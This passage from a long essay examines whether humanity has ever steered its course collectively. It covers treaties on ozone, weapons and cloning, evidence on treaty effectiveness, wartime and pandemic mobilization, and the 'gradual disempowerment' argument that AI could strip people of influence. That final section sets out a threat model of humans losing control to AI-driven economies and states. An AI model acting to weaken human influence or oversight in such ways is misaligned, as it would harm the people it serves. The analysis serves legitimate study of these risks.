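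The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists that tracks emissions, estimated that the world released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025. That was a record, and about two thirds more than in 1990. More encouragingly, the UN Environment Programme projected that year that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from 3°C to 3.5°C in projections made at the time of the Paris Agreement. The agreement may have contributed to this improvement, but so did cheap solar panels and batteries, which countries now buy for their own benefit.

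The ozone treaty has done more for the climate than Kyoto did, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a study that found the ozone treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. In 2016 its members agreed to phase down the hydrofluorocarbons that had replaced CFCs, which should avoid between 0.3°C and 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Barrett would therefore divide the climate problem into separate agreements on particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. In an article he co-wrote for Project Syndicate in January 2024, he still called for narrow, binding agreements on the Montreal model. He doesn't think the model would transfer easily, though, because customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs but can't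 tell from a steel beam how much coal went into making it.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate it. For some years countries tried to vaccinate almost everyone, with mixed results. An intensified campaign under the American doctor Donald Henderson began in 1967, and its staff found that searching for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case worked better. The last person to catch the disease naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

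This is as clear a case as any of people setting a goal and achieving it. Governments announced the aim in advance, changed their method when it worked badly, and got the result they wanted, which has lasted for almost fifty years. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on it during the Cold War.

Smallpox eradication is less useful as evidence of whether humanity can resist competition, because no country gained an advantage over its rivals from having the disease. Countries that had already eliminated it still had to vaccinate travellers and children in case it returned, so they saved money when it disappeared elsewhere. Governments had some temptation to let others pay, and the campaign was often short of funds. But it cost only about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, so a few willing governments could keep it going.

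### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union, which proposed eradicating smallpox, also produced the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the programme had kept tonnes of the virus ready for use. Eradication made this weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating their people.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, made biological weapons illegal, and nearly every state has joined it. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought that biological weapons added little to what nuclear weapons could do. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed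 at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks about adding them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, but predicts that governments would struggle to agree on new obligations. So the convention does very well on the first test and badly on the third. The United States gave up its weapons before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union made more of them afterwards. Still, no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, as some did a century ago.

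Nuclear weapons are a better test of restraint because they are so useful to a government that fears invasion. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine countries have them today.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to build a bomb and to accept inspections, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built bombs. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. But South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining, and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes.

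The treaty was not the only cause of this. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, and many of its allies felt safe enough under its protection to go without a bomb. States with no interest in a bomb also had little reason to refuse to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study, and still found that ratifying the treaty made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That is plausible, since a country needs a bomb less if it can be fairly sure that its neighbours are not building one.

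*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that when a state cheats, the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites can only report the violation to the UN Security Council. The Council deadlocked over Syria's use of chemical weapons. The nuclear treaty stopped most countries from acquiring the bomb, but it required the least of those that already had it. The five original nuclear powers haven't disarmed, which Assadi attributes to a collective action problem.

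### Cloning and edited embryos

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Governments turned the agreement into guidelines and relaxed them as the danger proved smaller than feared.

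Asilomar is a good example of people being careful about a technology before it had hurt anyone. But a profession made the decision, not the world's states, and the pause lasted less than a year. It delayed experiments that the scientists still expected to carry out.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries went on to ban the cloning of people. An attempt at a worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed over whether to allow the cloning of embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

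Later that year the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, a change they could pass on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly permitted it.

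These bans have faced little competitive pressure so far. A country gains no advantage over its rivals from cloning a few people, and both procedures are still too risky for most parents to want them. If editing became safe and could prevent common diseases or raise intelligence, a country that refused it might worry about falling behind. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million from investors to study whether it could make embryo editing safe.

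### What 224 studies found

Famous cases may be misleading, because people remember the treaties that worked. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in *PNAS* the first attempt to combine all the statistical evidence on treaties' effects. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, of which 82 were good and detailed enough to combine.

Poirier and Hoffman concluded in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. They found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an apparent increase in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade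 produced one of the largest benefits, a reduction in child labour.

Outside trade and finance, a means of enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. This fits Barrett's account, because trade has a built-in punishment. If one country shuts out another's goods, the other can do the same, but no government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens.

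The team also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing rather than its ratification or entry into force. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal.

These results warrant caution. The combined studies covered only 53 treaties, and researchers did not choose them at random. To compare outcomes as different as air pollution and torture, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an effect by the uncertainty in measuring it. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one, so the average is a better measure of how confidently researchers detected effects than of how large those effects were. The finding on children's rights is also hard to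 interpret because almost every country has ratified that convention, leaving hardly any for comparison. In addition, the political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that human rights monitors became stricter over time, so a country's rating can fall while its conduct improves.

Countries don't join treaties at random, and some researchers suspect that treaties mostly attract states that would have behaved the same way without them. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this selection makes the effects of treaties hard to measure, but argue that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them.

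Better methods can reverse a finding that a treaty had no effect. Earlier studies had reached that finding about the 1985 Helsinki protocol on sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Isaksen (2018) argues that they did not adequately account for emission trends before the treaty, countries that acted before they ratified, or effects on neighbours outside it. Isaksen compared each member with a weighted mix of non-members and found that members' emissions were 22% lower after ten years than they would otherwise have been. Similar protocols cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 18% and volatile organic compounds by 20%. Hoffman's team would not have expected these results, because the protocols had no real means of enforcement.

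Even so, the average treaty probably achieves little. Barrett reaches much the same conclusion about environmental treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* and names the Montreal Protocol as one of the few that succeed. These successes refute the claim that humanity has never made a deliberate choice, but their small number suggests that such choices are rare.

### Treaties that ended and one that began

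Several agreements on weapons have recently failed the fourth test. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines led its members to destroy more than 50 million mines, although China, Russia and the United States never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. More than 150 countries remain, most of which don't expect Russia to invade them.

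The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up an entire class of missiles indefinitely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, notes that the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the agreement. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Only two governments chose New START, but an arms race between them would affect everyone.

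Governments are still making new treaties. The High Seas Treaty, which took effect on 17 January 2026, lets its members create protected areas in the nearly two thirds of the ocean that belong to no country. If members can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can usually decide, so one objector can't block a proposal. But existing fishing organisations keep their powers, and it will be years before anyone can tell whether the treaty has protected much marine life.

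### Did people give up anything they needed?

| Agreement | Nearly all states? | Against incentives? | Changed the outcome? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Yes | For poorer countries | Yes | Yes |
| Smallpox eradication | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons ban | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Yes, but with secret violations |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Almost | Yes | Probably | Yes |
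| Cloning and embryo editing | No treaty, many national bans | Not yet | Probably | So far |
| Kyoto | No | For a few countries | Disputed | No |
| Paris | Yes, before the US left | Hardly | Perhaps a little | Too early to tell |
| Landmine ban | No | For some countries | Yes | Weakening |
| New START | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| High Seas Treaty | Not yet | Partly | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

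A sceptic could conclude from the table that bans succeed only where the banned thing was of little use. Nobody wanted smallpox, generals doubted that biological weapons were useful, and rich countries could replace CFCs at modest cost. Poland and Finland gave up landmines when they felt safe and reversed that decision when they no longer did. Economic theory gives this reading some support. Dugoua explains that the standard models predict countries will sign an environmental treaty only when it costs them little, and that such treaties therefore have little effect.

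However, something can seem useless in hindsight because people have learned to live without it, so it helps to look at what they expected at the time. Dugoua mentions a 1983 estimate that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would make prices several times higher. Replacing CFCs became cheap partly because the treaty made companies look for alternatives. The sceptical reading also fits nuclear weapons poorly, since they still appeal to states. Dozens of countries could afford a bomb and have not built one, though many of them rely on an ally that has.

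The record therefore suggests that humanity has a real but narrow ability to make deliberate collective choices. This seems to work best when the harm falls on powerful countries as well as weak ones, when the producers or facilities are few and easy to monitor, and when those who give something up get something in return. The ozone treaty had all of these advantages, but efforts to limit climate change have few of them because nearly every business burns fossil fuels or buys from one that does.

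All the clear successes also involved stopping something. They show that people can sometimes block an outcome that almost everyone rejects. Governments have not yet managed to hold warming below a chosen limit, which is closer to choosing a direction because it requires rebuilding the world's energy supply.

### Did humanity choose, or did governments?

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened for signature. Diplomats had negotiated it with help from scientists and under pressure from companies and campaigners, and hardly anyone else had a say. Defenders of the conceptual version of the objection can therefore credit the result to a group of states rather than to humanity.

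No state or small group of states could have protected the ozone layer for long if the others had kept making CFCs. The members of the Montreal Protocol share a goal, a panel of scientists that reports on progress, and a meeting at which they can tighten the rules. By Chin and colleagues' definition, they jointly control the use of these chemicals. Almost everyone alive lives under a government that takes part.

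People don't necessarily consent to a decision because their government takes part in it. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that in the last years of the smallpox campaign, vaccinators in parts of South Asia broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. Their governments had agreed to eradication without their consent. Most people would presumably have voted to end smallpox or save the ozone layer, so it matters less in those cases that nobody asked them.

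Nuclear weapons are different, because people would probably not have chosen the arrangement governments made. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. All the countries that had them stayed away from the negotiations and kept their weapons.

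## Does humanity have control that it rarely uses?

Treaties that clearly changed the world are rare, but a person can be in control without doing much. A teacher who lets a class run its own discussion is still in charge if she would step in to stop a fight. Humanity might similarly have left its trajectory alone while keeping the power to intervene.

Latent control is power that humanity has but rarely uses. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity "loses the ability to meaningfully exert any influence" over where civilization goes. Losing that ability would therefore count as disempowerment even if humanity hadn't been using it.

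### The rider and the horse

Philip Pettit often uses the image of a rider who lets a horse choose its own path but would pull the reins if it strayed. His main point is that the horse isn't free, because it goes where it likes only as long as the rider allows it. But the rider is in control even while doing nothing.

Pettit calls control that is rarely used "virtual control". In a 1995 essay, he used the idea to explain how self-interest can govern people who seldom think about it. Someone who buys coffee at the same café every morning doesn't compare prices, but would start to if the price doubled. Pettit has since applied the idea to government. *RSNSW Forum 2024 Philip Pettit keynote handout* (Pettit, 2024) says that a constitution can let citizens control what their government does "on an active or standby basis". Most voters never think about fishing quotas, but they could object if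 the government sold the whole catch to a minister's cousin.

A rider has standby control of a horse only if she notices when it strays, can use the reins to turn it before it reaches a cliff, and is willing to do so. If she could have stopped the horse but watched it walk off the cliff, she had latent control but not standby control.

Crises are better evidence than quiet times of whether humanity has control that it rarely uses. In quiet times, humanity may stay on an acceptable course even if it couldn't correct a bad one, just as a horse with no wish to stray stays on the path even if its rider couldn't control it.

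Humanity's ability to deflect asteroids is probably the closest it comes to having control that it rarely uses. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, and it had done so by about 2011. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour. With decades of warning, a similarly small push could make an asteroid miss Earth. But astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids big enough to destroy a city, and most of the work depends on one country's space agency.

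Standby control over competition between states is much harder to achieve. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, calls the division of the world into states "close to irreversible", because any state that gave up its power would fear that others would take its land and people. States could merge, but he sees no agent that anyone could ask to abolish the system. So citizens might have standby control over their own government while nobody has it over the system in which governments compete. But Pettit is discussing a world without states, and governments can limit an arms race without abolishing states.

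### If everyone wanted it, would it happen?

One test of latent control is whether something would happen if all of humanity wanted it. If it is physically possible, it usually would happen if everyone knew their part and chose to do it. This is close to what Collins means by an ability of humanity.

But people can want an outcome without choosing to do their part, as in the example of the ten countries with smoky factories. So humanity can fail the test even when everyone wants the same thing.

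Real agreement is never unanimous, so a more useful question is what a large majority could do. Suppose most citizens of a democracy want a company to switch off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model. The company has legal rights and can appeal to the courts, and the legislature may be busy with something else. Even two thirds of citizens might not get their way, and they certainly couldn't get it quickly. On this view, people already lack much of the control they fear losing to AI.

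The opposite view is that a large majority can get almost anything it cares enough about. Legislators want to keep their seats, and they can change the laws that protect the company. In the United States, two thirds of each house of Congress can override a presidential veto. Legal protections slow majorities down, but earlier majorities created many of them, partly to stop themselves from acting in haste.

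In a 2014 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page also found that average citizens had little influence after accounting for what the rich and organized interest groups wanted. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the middle class and the rich usually agreed, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of their disagreements. Most of the polls were about issues that few people would march for, so 43% may understate what an angry majority can get, but control that works that often is too unreliable to depend on when a mistake could be disastrous.

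Majorities can also fail because they don't include the people with the most power, such as generals, company owners and senior officials. Humans still hold the power in such cases, but they hold it unequally. This makes humanity's latent control seem weaker, because if 5% of people can prevent what the other 95% want, the decision belongs to the 5%.

### Agreement that nobody can see

People who agree can also fail to act because they don't know that they agree. One cause is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, hiding what one really wants because of social pressure or fear. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it can keep an unpopular government or custom going for decades.

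Kuran had earlier illustrated the idea with ten people who dislike their government. Each will protest only once a certain share of the ten are protesting. Suppose the shares they require are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which makes 10%, and nobody joins. Now suppose the second person requires 10% instead of 20%. She joins and brings the total to 20%, so the third person joins. That makes 30%, so the fourth joins, and the protest grows until nine of the ten are protesting.

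The day before, both groups would have looked equally obedient. The people may not know how close they are to acting. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans told pollsters the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Sometimes it isn't enough for everyone to learn what the others want. Scott Alexander imagines a country where a rule requires citizens to give themselves electric shocks, and they obey because they fear one another. Suppose each citizen receives a private letter revealing that all the others hate the rule. Each might still worry that the others had received no such letter and would go on punishing anyone who stopped. An announcement in a crowded square would work better, because everyone would see everyone else hear it. Their shared hatred of the rule would then be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone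 knows it, and so on.

Something similar may be happening with climate change. In a study published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed, on average, that only 43% of people in their country would. True support may be lower, since respondents didn't have to give any money.

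An experiment in Saudi Arabia suggests that correcting such mistakes can change what people do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in Riyadh privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many of their peers agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose modestly, from 23% to 32%.

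Better information also helps only if people already agree. If governments could read one another's minds, some would find their rivals more hostile than they had feared.

### War economies

During the Second World War, governments redirected their economies faster and further than almost anyone would have thought possible in peacetime. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates military spending as a share of national income in *The Economics of World War II* (1998).

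| Country | Early in the war | Later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% (1940) | 42% (1943) |
| United Kingdom | 15% (1939) | 53% (1941) |
| Soviet Union | 17% (1940) | 61% (1942) |
| Germany | 23% (1939) | 70% (1943) |

American factories made more than three million cars in 1941. The government stopped the production of cars for civilians in February 1942, and the car makers switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. The government achieved this with taxes, rationing, conscription and huge orders for weapons.

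Political agreement could come just as suddenly. Most Americans opposed entering the war for much of 1941. On 8 December, the day after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, only one member of Congress voted against declaring war on Japan.

The American mobilization is strong evidence that governments can have control within their own states that they rarely use. In 1939, little about the American economy suggested that the government could take over two fifths of it within four years. Timing also mattered, since the mobilization came soon enough to help defeat Germany but far too late to prevent the conquest of Poland and France.

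Rival coalitions, not humanity as a whole, mobilized for the Second World War. Much of what each side built went to destroying or defending against what the other had built, and the war killed at least 60 million people. No one decided what share of the world's output should go to weapons; each side spent more because the other did. The war therefore shows that governments had great control but that humanity failed catastrophically to coordinate. It can't show whether people would make a similar effort without a human enemy.

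### The COVID-19 pandemic

A pandemic is a better test, because a virus threatens every country and no country wants it to spread. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By early April, governments had ordered or asked about 3.9 billion people, half of humanity, to stay at home, according to a count by the news agency AFP. The count included curfews and recommendations as well as strict lockdowns. Even so, probably nothing else has changed so many people's daily lives so quickly.

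Governments responded to Covid-19 one at a time, watching what their neighbours did, without a common decision or a shared plan. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found in a 2020 study that rich countries largely followed one another's lead. New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus, while Sweden kept its restaurants and primary schools open. Much of the world still did similar things at the same time, like the five million people in Schwenkenbecher's example who each privately decide to cut their emissions.

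How quickly governments acted mattered a great deal. Where infections doubled every three days, a government that waited a week faced about five times as many infections.

Scientists and drug companies also developed a vaccine faster than ever before. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The previous record was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Decades of earlier research helped, and so did governments that ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year.

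Sharing the vaccines went much worse. Rich countries bought most of the early supply. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, a programme to distribute vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses that year but delivered less than half of them. Each government was answering to its own voters, like the finance minister who won't spend her citizens' money on clean air for other countries.

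### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, governments decided to negotiate an agreement to improve their response to future pandemics. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding and the first of its kind in the world. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. The United States stopped taking part in the talks in January 2025 and left WHO a year later.

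The agreement is not yet in force because governments left the hardest part of the negotiations to an annex, which they must adopt before they can sign the agreement. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement already sets a target for drug companies that join the scheme, which would make about 20% of their production available to WHO in a pandemic and donate at least half of that.

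Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged them to finish what the world had started. In July, WHO (2026) reported progress but said governments had agreed to keep talking.

Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom its advisory group should report to. Their views were converging, but some delegations said there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the accord's original architects was worried about the delays. In November, governments again promised to finish, this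 time by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the lockdowns began.

It is reasonable to draft a pandemic agreement carefully, since a vague one might fail in the next pandemic. But that pandemic could begin before negotiations end, and a government that expects to be among the first to receive medical supplies has little reason to hurry.

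### Shared fear or shared choice?

Both crises show that people can redirect an enormous amount of effort within months, but they are much weaker evidence that humanity can agree on how to use that effort.

We would expect people who have made a choice together to divide up the work, help those who can't manage their share, and keep going once the danger seems less urgent. People who only share a fear will act alike only while they are afraid. The campaign against smallpox and the repair of the ozone layer look like collective choices. The response to COVID-19 looks more like shared fear, because countries locked down at about the same time, competed for vaccines, and then spent years discussing how to share them.

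The vaccine programmes took planning, money and the ability to change course when a trial failed, but the planning happened within companies and governments, or among a few of them. A defender of the no-control objection could say that a herd of antelope fleeing a lion also redirects a lot of effort. That comparison is unfair to the programmes, but it fits humanity as a whole better, because humanity had no plan to follow.

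### Threats that arrive slowly

If people act only when frightened, they may never respond to slow threats. The AI researcher David Krueger writes that many people assume governments won't act on the largest risks from AI until after a catastrophic "warning shot" comparable to Chernobyl or 9/11.

Slow changes are also hard to notice. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Stocks could therefore shrink for a century without any generation seeing more than a modest decline.

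An emergency response may not suit a slow threat. In early April 2020, with half of humanity under some kind of lockdown, the world's daily carbon dioxide emissions were about 17% below the 2019 average. Emissions for the year fell by only about 5%, and they had largely recovered by the end of 2021. Staying at home stops cars and aircraft, but power stations, farms and steelworks keep running. Stopping global warming means replacing much of that equipment, which takes decades and can't depend on people staying frightened.

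People have sometimes acted on slow or distant threats before they caused mass deaths. NASA began searching for dangerous asteroids before one had destroyed a city, although astronomers had watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before most of the harm had occurred. Both dangers were measurable, and a few governments or companies could do most of what was needed to address them.

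A disaster can also start work that continues long after the fear has faded. In 1953 a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, where engineers had warned that the dikes were too weak. The Dutch then spent more than forty years building dams and storm barriers, under a law that committed the state to the project. When they finished the main works in 1997, many of the people paying for them were too young to remember the flood.

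## If nobody steers, what could humanity lose to AI?

If nobody has ever steered civilization, as the no-control objection holds, it is surprising that things have gone so well for most people now alive, who can expect to live far longer than their ancestors did. One explanation is that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and religions needed believers. This dependence made all of them more responsive to human needs, even when nobody intended it.

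*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by the AI researchers Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud and their colleagues, argues that AI could end this dependence. Humanity might then lose its influence over its future without any machine seizing power. That could happen whether or not humanity was ever in control.

### The argument claim by claim

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
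2. Two things keep them that way: people's explicit influence and implicit alignment.
3. Both weaken as AI replaces human work and thought.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others.
6. If this continues, people will become permanently unable to affect their future, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

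People exert explicit influence through deliberate choices, such as voting or shopping. Implicit alignment is the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they can't function without people. A government that wants steel, for example, has a reason to keep steelworkers healthy and teach their children to read, even if no voter asks for it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

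In the economy, people's influence as customers is closely linked to their work. Consumer spending makes up about two thirds of US output, so firms mostly make what people will buy. But most people can buy things only because someone pays them to work, and pay has long accounted for more than half of the income from production. If firms replaced their workers with AI, those workers would lose much of their influence as customers too.

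Elections could continue while AI systems advised ministers, drafted laws and ran the offices that carry them out. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch. Until now, ideas that stopped people from surviving or having children have tended to die out with their believers. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas after the believers were gone.

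The fourth claim is about harms that are already profitable. A betting company that profits from gamblers who can't stop could use AI to work out when each one is easiest to tempt. The fifth is about how money, laws and public opinion influence one another. Firms that grow rich from AI could lobby for laws that make them richer, and pay for media that make those laws popular. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

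### An old trend

A sceptic could reply that machines have been replacing workers for two centuries and that AI only continues the trend. Labour's share of income roughly measures how much an economy still pays for human work. Economists once treated this share as nearly constant, but in the United States it has been falling for about 25 years.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output in businesses other than farms | 66.2% (late 1960), 63.9% (early 2000) | 52.8% (April to June 2026) |
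| Employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 51% (January to March 2026) | 49.6% (July to September 2026) |

The latest figure in the first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The earlier ones come from Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*. The measure in this row leaves out government and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. The second measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees, so the two can differ for the same period. For the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau's figure was 53.7%, while the columnist Greg Ip calculated 51% on the second measure, according to WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). Journalists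 often don't distinguish between the measures. Crosby calls the Bureau's figure a share of GDP, and EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) calls it a share of national income.

Both measures are at record lows. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

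However, most of the fall in labour's share came before AI could have caused it. *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (2026) quotes work by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that in 2022 labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) found that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones, both in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from activity shifting between parts of the economy. If the Bureau's figure kept falling at its average rate since 2000, it would take about another 125 years to reach zero.

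So the sceptic is right about the data so far. But a trend can be harmless for a long time before it does harm. In nineteenth-century America, railways and steam engines took over much of the heavy work, yet the number of horses grew, partly because people needed them to carry goods to and from the stations. The country had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over the remaining work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could reach a similar point, when machines can do the new jobs as well as the old ones. We can't tell what would happen then from the fact that workers have found other work for a century.

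### Did states treat people well because they needed them?

Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people so well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his view, countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies, so competition favoured democracy.

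Duvenaud expects AI to reverse that pressure. Once machines can do the work and the fighting, a citizen costs the state money and gives it little in return. Perhaps 30% or 40% of people would have no job, and would have time to protest by blocking roads. He thinks a state that allowed such protests would collapse, so governments would restrict them, and they would no longer need to let people move around freely to get to work.

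Some history fits Duvenaud's account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30 in February 1918, during a war that depended on both. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. If he is right, though, democracy spread largely by selection, which partly supports the no-control objection.

Slavery shows that people can be economically essential and still lack political power and basic rights. Before the Civil War, cotton made up more than half of American exports by value, and enslaved people grew most of it. Slaveholders depended heavily on them, yet enslaved people could not vote or leave, and an owner could sell their children.

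Serfdom raises the same difficulty. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, which made the surviving workers more valuable. In England, wages rose despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, lords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of workers can even cause serfdom, because landowners who would otherwise have to compete for workers have a reason to stop them leaving.

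Being needed therefore helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them, by leaving, striking or refusing to fight. How much it helps also depends on what it costs to replace them. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths among enslaved people outnumbered births for generations, and planters replaced those who died by buying more captives from Africa. British planters took more interest in keeping enslaved mothers and babies alive once campaigners threatened to end that supply.

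Duvenaud's claim is more convincing if it says that people have done best where they were both hard to replace and free to refuse. This version supports the warning just as well, because capable AI would make almost everyone easy to replace, and people who aren't needed can't gain anything by striking.

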